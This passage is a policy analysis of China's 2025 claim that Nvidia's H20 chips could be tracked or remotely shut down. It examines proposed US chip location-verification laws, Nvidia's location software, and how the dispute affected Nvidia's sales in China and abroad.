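Nvidia also did not mention location in its statement to the Associated Press. In December 2025, after months of private demonstrations, it confirmed that it had location software. This suggests that the CAC was at least partly right to call the technology mature, though customers had to install the software themselves.

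The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* reports that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia. A denial could not meet that demand, and it is hard to say what would have. Nvidia could have let Chinese engineers read its firmware, shared documentation for the chip's control registers, or paid an independent laboratory to test a random sample of H20s. Each would have made a hidden function less likely without ruling it out. Nvidia would also have had to show valuable secrets to a government that was helping its competitors. It is unclear what material Nvidia gave the CAC.

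### How state media said a backdoor could work

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published the most detailed Chinese report on 10 August. An English version on Futu News describes two ways to build a hidden shut-off into an H20.

One method would use the circuits that manage the chip's power. After a trigger, such as a set number of hours or a certain temperature or voltage, these circuits could cut power to the chip's core or push the voltage to an unstable level, causing the chip to malfunction. Yuyuan Tantian's simplest example was a chip that switched itself off after 500 hours of use.

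The other would change the firmware that starts the chip. At each start-up, the firmware would check conditions such as the chip's location or whether somebody had authorised its use. This closely resembles the boot locks that American researchers had publicly proposed.

Both designs are technically plausible. But these passages explain what an engineer could build, and do not describe anything that a laboratory found in an H20. The triggers also differ in whether anyone needs to contact the chip, and in how easily an owner could discover them:

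| Trigger | Does it need a signal from outside? | How an owner could look for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A timer, such as 500 hours of use | No | Run some chips past the limit |
| A temperature or voltage | No | Test chips in many conditions, though a rare combination might never come up |
| A check on location or authorisation at start-up | A location check would; a licence stored on the chip would not | Restart chips offline and see whether they still work |
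| A command to a running chip | Yes | Monitor or block the server's network traffic |

Yuyuan Tantian described the power and firmware designs as ways to achieve "remote shutdown", but a shutdown triggered by a timer is not remote. The chip's designer would set the time in advance and could not change it later, so the timer would be useless in a crisis that nobody had predicted. However, it would work on a chip with no internet connection, which a remote command could not reach.

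If Nvidia had set every H20 to stop after 500 hours, many Chinese data centres would have failed long before the CAC summoned the company, and the CAC mentioned no such failures in its notice. AI companies usually run their GPUs around the clock, so a chip would reach 500 hours in just under 21 days. Chinese companies were already buying H20s before the US restricted them in April 2025, and even a chip that began work in mid-April could have run for about 2,500 hours by the day of the summons. This does not rule out a timer set for five years or a trigger that Nvidia put in only some chips.

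Yuyuan Tantian's article concluded that the H20 was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe, and that consumers could choose not to buy it. A chip's energy use and speed have no bearing on whether it contains a backdoor, so the article reads partly as purchasing advice.

### Whether the H20 contained a hidden function

No public evidence from the episode shows that the H20 could be tracked or shut down. The CAC cited unnamed experts, and Yuyuan Tantian described possible designs for such functions. Even the Chinese specialists quoted in CTILS's *Experts* (2025), a Chinese report from the day after the summons, said that backdoor risks would do great damage to Nvidia's global business "if validated". One of them, Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, defended the summons as normal international practice.

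Outside experts had little to examine. Schneier reported the accusation without saying whether he thought it was true. A reader commenting on the post quoted Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, as "skeptical" because the announcement contained so little detail, though Triolo had not tested a chip.

Other readers raised technical doubts. One asked how a shutdown command could reach a GPU that sits inside a server and does not handle its own network connection. Another pointed out that a military data centre would probably have no outside connection. These comments are anonymous or nearly so, but their reasoning is sound, though incomplete. To use a remote command, Nvidia would also have to work through software on the server, such as its own driver, and the owner could monitor that software's traffic.

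A reader also suggested grinding down a sample chip layer by layer and comparing it with one known to be good. That could reveal an extra circuit if only a few chips had been altered. It would be much less useful if every H20 had the circuit, since there would be no clean chip for comparison, and it would not reveal a function hidden in firmware. Checking billions of transistors one by one would be impractical, but a determined government laboratory could look for suspicious circuits in places such as the power controls. China has the expertise to try this.

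Nvidia also had a strong commercial reason not to install a kill switch. If a Chinese laboratory had found one, the company could have lost its business in China and much of its business elsewhere. This argument is not conclusive, because intelligence agencies have sometimes persuaded or deceived companies into weakening their products. It would also apply less to a secret mechanism that the US government had planted without Nvidia's knowledge. Still, the accusation appears unproven, and its simplest versions seem unlikely because owners could have discovered such features through ordinary use.

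### Whether Nvidia could add one later

Nvidia could probably write firmware that made an H20 refuse to run without a licence, because its GPUs accept firmware that Nvidia has signed. The CAC has a better case when it argues that Nvidia could add such a control than when it claims that Nvidia already has.

But a chip's owner would have to install that firmware, and the CAC has more power over Chinese owners than Nvidia does. It could tell data centres to test each release on a few isolated machines for several weeks before installing it elsewhere. The Ministry of State Security gave similar advice in its July warning, which recommended a strategy for patches, regular checks of device logs and monitoring for abnormal traffic. Those measures would help against a remote command or a crude lock, but would help less against an update with a delayed trigger. Refusing updates altogether would leave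 security flaws unrepaired.

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software, is a less likely route, because its agent only reads data and customers can inspect the source code.

A secret location tracker would be more practical than a secret shut-off, because it would not need to interfere with the chip's work. Any software with network access could estimate its location by timing its messages to a server abroad or recording the network address. But a Chinese data centre could block those messages, and the estimate would usually be too rough to identify a building. An intelligence agency looking for a large data centre in China could probably do better with satellite images of its power supply and cooling equipment.

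### Whether US law might require one

The CAC's accusation was best supported where it cited American lawmakers. Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, Foster wanted a lock on unlicensed chips, and the White House had endorsed exploring location verification eight days before the summons.

But these were plans for future exports, and they did not suit the H20 well. Lawmakers wanted to find chips that had reached China without permission, whereas Nvidia sold the H20 there openly. A location check on a lawfully sold H20 would only have confirmed that it was in China. The Act might not have covered the H20 anyway, because Nvidia had designed it to stay below the performance limits that defined most of the chips the bill covered. The bill would not have applied to H20s that were already in Chinese data centres and stayed there with the same owner.

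The bill's scope may have added to the alarm. According to heise, the original proposal would have covered even powerful gaming graphics cards such as the GeForce RTX 5090. The June 2026 text excludes such cards and adds the rule about kill switches, so the CAC would have found less to object to in the main bill if it had written its notice a year later.

Foster has since given Chinese critics new material with the stricter bill he plans for next year. In November 2026, the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported on the bill under a headline warning of chips with trackers that could be shut off at will. *芯片装追踪说关就关！美议员逼宫英伟达* (2026) describes a plan to verify licences before advanced GPUs go online, and to use ping-based location checks to shut down those that are unlicensed or in embargoed areas. This would combine a licence with a geofence, much as Yuyuan Tantian had imagined for the start-up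 firmware. According to the headline, the lawmaker also wants to weld the location mechanism into the GPU, although a ping-based check can run in software.

China's claim about American intentions has become stronger since 2025 for location checks, because Congress may soon require them in some form. The claim remains speculative for remote shut-off, which some members of Congress support but the main bill does not include. None of this is evidence about whether the H20s Nvidia had already sold could be tracked or shut down.

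### What came after the summons

It is unclear how the CAC's inquiry ended or whether the regulator ever tested an H20. The government's demands broadened over the following weeks. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that China was requiring Nvidia's processors to undergo a security review. The article adds that AMD also had to reassure Beijing about its chips. By 12 August, authorities had also urged Chinese firms to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

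In July 2026, US senators moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, argued that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served nobody's interest. In the statement that Chow quotes, Liu objected to putting "negative content about China" into the bill and told the United States to stop politicising trade and technology. Liu did not mention tracking, backdoors or the H20.

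The Chinese government used similar language in November about the new US rule on remote access to AI chips. The Commerce Ministry expressed strong dissatisfaction and threatened countermeasures, and the Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026) by 俄罗斯卫星通讯社, the Chinese service of the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The rule would require foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies to obtain a US licence within 90 days. For a government that wants its companies to keep using those data centres, losing access may be more urgent than a possible backdoor.

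These statements are weak evidence that Beijing did not have a confirmed backdoor to show. The debate in Congress about compulsory tracking would have been a good time to reveal one, since it would have embarrassed both Nvidia and Washington. But embassy statements are usually general, and a government that had found a backdoor might keep it secret in order to study or exploit it.

Chinese officials do not appear to have commented on Nvidia's requirement of 30 November 2026 in the days after the company announced it. The Chinese technology press covered it more calmly than it had covered Foster's plan. 快科技's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) explained that Fleet Intelligence would help foreign cloud companies get through US export checks, and told readers not to think of it as a GPS tracker built into the GPU or a remote shutdown system. According to 林's *輝達防走私新武器 10萬顆GPU可驗位置* (2026), a report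 for a Taiwanese news site, Nvidia has stressed the same two points.

On 3 December, hours before Jensen Huang appeared at the Senate hearing, an Agence France-Presse reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about smuggling. The reporter said that lawmakers who had attended Huang's earlier closed session had described him as admitting that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Mao Ning, the ministry's spokesperson, replied that she did not know the details but that China's position on US chip controls was consistent (新浪新闻, *美议员称黄仁勋在听证会上承认，英伟达有一些芯片被转移到中国，外交部回应*, 2026). The state broadcaster reported the same answer but left out the lawmakers' claim, describing the question only as one about the closed session (黄 and 赵, *视频丨外交部：中方对于美国对华出口芯片管制的立场是一贯的*, 2026).

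The new requirement could still bring the CAC back into the dispute. Taken literally, "neoclouds outside the United States" includes Chinese companies that rent out lawfully bought Nvidia chips. If Nvidia applied the rule to them, they would have to send serial numbers and location data from Chinese data centres to an American company, which might pass the data to the US government. The CAC could then cite the requirement, instead of unnamed experts, as evidence that someone abroad could track Nvidia chips in China, but it would still have no evidence that anyone could shut them down.

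## What pressure from both governments does to Nvidia

American and Chinese officials can each read what Nvidia tells the other government, so an answer that satisfies one can cause trouble with the other. When Nvidia confirmed that it had software for locating chips, it showed Washington that the checks were practical and gave Beijing a reason to believe the CAC. Nvidia reassured customers in China by denying that it had hidden controls, but this meant opposing an idea that some members of Congress liked.

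### How the squeeze works

Nvidia (2026) told investors in its report for the quarter to 26 July that "draft bills have impacted and may in the future negatively impact our business". It gave the H20 as an example, saying that after American legislators proposed mandatory features for chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which discouraged customers from buying it.

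A company can face lawsuits for misleading its investors, so this statement deserves more weight than a blog post. But companies use these lists of risks to cover almost anything that might go wrong, and Nvidia had an interest in blaming the bills. It did not estimate how many sales it had lost this way.

The same passage contains what may be Nvidia's plainest public objection to compulsory tracking. The company again grouped location checks with remote shut-off, warning that the US government might require "chip tracking and throttling mechanisms" that could impair a GPU after unauthorised use or in an unauthorised location. It said such mandates could introduce vulnerabilities and reduce demand.

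Nvidia's reassurances have also caused it trouble in Washington. Jensen Huang denied that anyone was diverting chips to China, and senators cited that denial when they asked the Commerce Department to review the company's export licences. According to CBS News, he also used to be certain that China was not using American chips to train its weapons.

Nvidia can satisfy Washington more easily than Beijing. It can demonstrate a location check to U.S. officials, but no demonstration can prove to Chinese officials that a chip has no hidden functions. A new feature may therefore add to their doubts, which would remain even if Nvidia withdrew the feature.

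However, American officials mostly want to check chips outside China, while the CAC asked about chips inside it. If the check runs in software, Nvidia can require it in Malaysia and leave it out in Shanghai. That would be much harder with a tracker built into every chip, which may be one reason Nvidia objects to hardware controls in particular.

The table shows how officials would probably interpret each choice.

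| Choice | Likely reading in Washington | Likely reading in Beijing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No location feature | Nvidia is refusing to help find smuggled chips | Better than a known tracker, but there could still be a secret one |
| Optional software | The checks are feasible, but smugglers will not install them | Nvidia can track chips; tolerable while Chinese owners can refuse |
| Software required of some customers | A useful start that depends on Nvidia's goodwill | Nvidia is helping to enforce US export controls; alarming if Chinese companies must use it |
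| Legal mandate on all exports | The strongest assurance, if Commerce enforces it | The US government decides what goes into American chips, whatever Nvidia promises |

These readings are inferences, and events have tested only some of them. The CAC summoned Nvidia more than four months before the company confirmed that it had location software, so the lack of an announced feature did not protect it from being summoned. The requirement for foreign neoclouds is too recent to show much about how either government will respond.

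Neither government has a single view. In 2025 Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location checks make sense only if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that it might soon stop caring. The White House did relax its rules and approve sales to China, but Congress tried to stop them, so Nvidia had to deal with conflicting pressure from within the US government.

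### Sales in China before and after the H20 dispute

If the CAC's accusation had caused most of Nvidia's losses in China, sales should have held up until the summons on 31 July 2025. The H20 and the more powerful H200 both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, so its figures for Hopper sales cover both chips:

| Quarter ending | Data-centre Hopper sales to China | Circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- |
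| 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | The US began requiring a licence for the H20 that month |
| 26 April 2026 | None | The US had granted licences, but the Chinese government was restricting sales |
| 26 July 2026 | Under $0.9 billion | Nvidia had begun shipping H200s |
| 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | Nvidia announced a halt three weeks later |

The first two figures come from Nvidia's report for the quarter to April 2026. The third is an upper limit, because Nvidia disclosed only that the shipments were less than 1% of its $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue.

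In April 2025, more than three months before the summons, the US government began requiring licences for the H20. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20s and parts orders it could no longer use. The US government began granting licences in August, but the Chinese government was advising companies to avoid the chip and restricted sales, and Nvidia could not sell its stock. Nvidia's reports to investors do not describe the government orders to Chinese companies or the reasons for them.

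The H200 followed a similar course. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that President Trump agreed to allow sales to approved Chinese customers after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025. The US eased its licensing policy in January 2026 and approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Nvidia told investors in its report for the quarter to April that it had earned nothing from the licences and did not know whether China would allow any imports. It recorded another $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200s in the first half of its financial year.

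China did let some H200s in. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000, and Nvidia's licensed sales reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November, Colette Kress, interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

AsiaOne also relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The chips would be worth $21 billion to $30 billion at the $36,000 to $50,000 each implied by CAIS Action Fund's valuation of smuggled chips, but Nvidia has recorded less than $3.3 billion in sales of licensed H200s since February. Exports to Hong Kong also need a US licence, and in August Nvidia said its licences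 covered "small amounts". Nvidia might still own most of the chips, or the US might have approved many more since August, but the figure could also be wrong.

The annual figures show a slower decline because they include other products, such as gaming GPUs. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, from its annual accounts, gives revenue from customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong:

| Financial year ending | Revenue | Share of Nvidia's total |
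| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |

The middle figure is higher than the $17 billion Nvidia originally reported for the same year because the company has since changed how it assigns revenue to countries. A Chinese company might have its chips delivered elsewhere, so not all of this hardware went to China.

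China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell much faster than the dollar amount because Nvidia grew so quickly in other markets. If China had kept its 19% share, it would have brought in about $41 billion in the latest year, more than twice the actual figure. The difference is only a rough guide to what Nvidia lost, because much of the growth elsewhere came from Blackwell chips that Nvidia could not sell in China.

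China mattered much less to Nvidia's business by the latest quarter. Licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion, about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia reported for the three months to 25 October. China's share had been about 12% in the quarter to April 2025.

### What explains the lost sales

US licensing explains almost all of the collapse in Nvidia's China sales in April 2025, but much less of what happened from August, when Nvidia had licences it could not use. US conditions still made the sales less attractive. Nvidia told investors that H200s had to be inspected in the United States before shipment, which incurred a 25% import tariff that the company could not pass on to customers. The inspection might also worry a Chinese security official, since American authorities could handle every chip on its way from the factory in Taiwan.

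China's support for its own chipmakers better explains the restrictions that followed. According to AsiaOne, Beijing restricted the H200 because it wanted to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. In 2025, Transformer noted reported plans to triple China's AI chip production the following year and growing momentum at the Chinese chip designer Cambricon. If Alibaba or Tencent could buy as many H200s as it wanted, it would have less reason to help a domestic supplier improve.

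China's H200 imports fit this explanation fairly well. A government convinced that Washington could switch off Nvidia's chips would be unlikely to let several of its largest internet companies install 10,000 each. Letting in a limited number would ease a shortage while leaving most of the market to domestic suppliers. But a cautious security agency might also limit imports, so that a shutdown wouldn't affect too much of the country's computing power. The August 2025 advice was strictest about government work, which also fits a security motive.

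Bargaining between the governments probably played a part too. The US allowed H200 sales after a meeting between the two presidents, and according to AsiaOne, Washington and Beijing had negotiated the licensing agreement. Chinese officials could have held back import approvals to get something in return, such as access to better chips. That would help explain why they restricted a product their own companies wanted. However, officials rarely disclose such tactics, and almost any delay could look like a bargaining tactic afterwards.

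The November halt is different because Nvidia announced it, and American politics is at least as plausible a cause as anything in China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) links it to scrutiny of Nvidia's China sales after revelations about Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. In Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story, Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, says the board recognises that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", which could refer to either government or both.

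Security fears were therefore not the main cause of the first collapse, but their effect afterwards can't be measured. If Chinese companies had kept buying at the early 2025 rate of $4.6 billion a quarter, they would have spent about $14 billion in the three quarters to April 2026. That is a rough estimate of the sales that Beijing's motives together might have cost Nvidia. Buyers may have been stockpiling in early 2025, which would make the estimate too high, but demand for computing power has grown since, which would make it too low.

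Beijing would probably have restricted Nvidia's chips even without security fears. In its July 2026 report, Nvidia mentions the Chinese government's questions about vulnerabilities only in connection with the H20, but Beijing also restricted the H200. The security accusation may have made the first restrictions easier to justify to Chinese companies. If Congress had never proposed tracking, Nvidia might have sold somewhat more H20s in late 2025, but Beijing would still have had strong reasons to limit them.

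### What the demand for smuggled chips implies

Private buyers in China do not seem very afraid of a kill switch. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Smuggled chips are the ones American officials most want to find, so a company that expected Nvidia to be able to shut them down would be taking a large risk with its money by buying them.

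Some buyers may have been worried but bought anyway. The historian Chris Miller told Transformer in 2025 that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were still far better than anything China could produce, and no Chinese company could buy them legally. Buyers may also trust their own precautions, such as keeping chips off the internet and refusing firmware updates.

A company can also reasonably accept a risk that its government rejects. A company whose GPUs stopped working would lose money and perhaps rent replacements, but if every American GPU in China stopped during a crisis over Taiwan, there would be no replacements to rent. The CAC has to consider that possibility even if it is very unlikely.

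Lawful purchases are better evidence of what large companies think, because these companies could have followed official advice and bought Chinese chips. A year after the summons, Chinese customers spent $2.4 billion on licensed Nvidia chips in a single quarter. So Nvidia probably lost most of its sales because governments intervened, not because customers stopped trusting its products.

None of this shows how Chinese companies would respond to compulsory location checks, since the chips they have been buying do not have them. If the Chip Security Act made smuggled chips less attractive, its sponsors would consider that a success. Nvidia should be more concerned about lawful customers outside China, who would have to accept the same checks.

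### Buyers in other countries

There is very little public evidence from those customers. The closest comes from Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, the Illinois firm with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that if promising to adopt Fleet Intelligence would help his company win approval for GPUs, "by all means, we're going to do it".

Rudometkin's complaint about "another hurdle" was about the new US rules that require licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. He said honest customers who had already passed background checks now had to go through another layer of compliance, and he feared the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". He supported extra safeguards against dishonest buyers.

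His answer supports the argument that buyers will accept tracking in return for easier access to chips. But he is one reseller who earns money when sales go through, and he would not be sending Nvidia data about his own machines. A government ministry or a bank in Kuala Lumpur might feel differently. He also commented on Nvidia's software the day the company announced the requirement, so he had no experience of it in practice.

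Nvidia is more pessimistic in its July 2026 report. It says export controls have led foreign customers to leave American chips out of their products, and have encouraged some governments to ask Nvidia's customers to buy from its competitors. It does not name these customers or governments, or say how many sales it lost. Its complaint also covers licensing delays, changing rules and outright bans, any of which would matter more to most buyers than a location check.

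Nvidia's total foreign sales grew by roughly two-thirds while Congress was openly debating compulsory tracking, so they do not show foreign customers leaving en masse. Customers with headquarters outside the United States accounted for about $53 billion of revenue in the six months to July 2026, up from about $32 billion a year earlier. Their share of revenue fell from 35% to 30% because American customers increased their spending even faster.

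This is weak evidence about the effect of tracking, because Nvidia had not yet made its software compulsory for foreign neoclouds. The foreign total also includes Taiwanese server makers that build machines for customers elsewhere, including in the United States. The evidence does suggest that the damage Nvidia attributes to draft bills is mostly limited to China, where the government had other reasons to discourage purchases.

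Researchers could survey data-centre operators in South-East Asia and the Gulf on whether they would prefer a chip with a location check and a quick licence, or one without a check that might take months to arrive. The answers would be more useful than the sales totals or another prediction from Washington. Nvidia could also publish how many neoclouds accept or refuse its new requirement, although it would have little reason to publicise refusals.

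### Whether a mandate could help Nvidia

Nvidia's requirement gives foreign neoclouds that dislike Fleet Intelligence a reason to buy from AMD instead. Under the Chip Security Act, they could not avoid the checks by switching to another American supplier. Nvidia has complained to investors that export controls affect it disproportionately and may favour competitors whose chips fall outside them. A requirement on all advanced American data-centre chips would at least avoid that problem among American firms.

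A location-verification requirement could give Nvidia an advantage. Its Fleet Intelligence software is already in use, and the company could spread the cost of improving it over far more chips than a smaller rival could. If Commerce did not accept the software as a way to comply, Nvidia and its rivals would all have more work to do.

A mandate would also spare Nvidia from deciding which customers to check and what to do when a server disappears. If it is lenient now, senators will ask why, and if it is strict, customers may accuse it of treating them unfairly. Under a law, Nvidia could point both groups to the same published rule, which foreign buyers could also read.

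Nvidia seems to see the appeal of this in a related area, since it has asked Congress to write Commerce's remote-access rules into law. At the December Senate hearing, Jim Banks suggested that Huang now supported the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had lobbied against a year earlier. Huang replied that he did not recall the comment, according to Faisal.

But Chinese officials might not accept American law as an excuse. In September 2025, China's antitrust regulators published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the terms of their approval for its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. US export controls had required Nvidia to offer weaker chips in China, and the regulators found that this discriminated unfairly against Chinese customers. They could also fault Nvidia for tracking its chips, even if American law required it.

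A mandate would not bind Huawei. It would help Nvidia against AMD but could hurt it against Chinese suppliers, especially as their chips improve. A law would also be harder to withdraw than a company policy.

Passing the Act might also reduce the uncertainty that Nvidia blames for some of its losses, but only if the law settled whether more requirements would follow. Commerce would still have to study further mechanisms, and Chinese officials could cite Bill Foster's planned licensing bill as they cited the earlier proposals. The June text does not flatly ban remote shut-off. Such a ban would help, because Nvidia could then offer customers a more reliable assurance than its own word.

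For now, a mandate would cost Nvidia little in Chinese data-centre sales, because it expects none from licensed Hopper chips. Nvidia also has less to lose by accommodating the US government than it did in early 2025, when those sales were worth $4.6 billion a quarter. That may partly explain why it announced compulsory location software less than two weeks after announcing the halt, though the congressional investigation is a more obvious reason. Nvidia still sells gaming and workstation GPUs in China, and it told investors in August that it wanted to return with a data-centre product both governments would approve. Compulsory tracking would make the Chinese government less likely to approve one.
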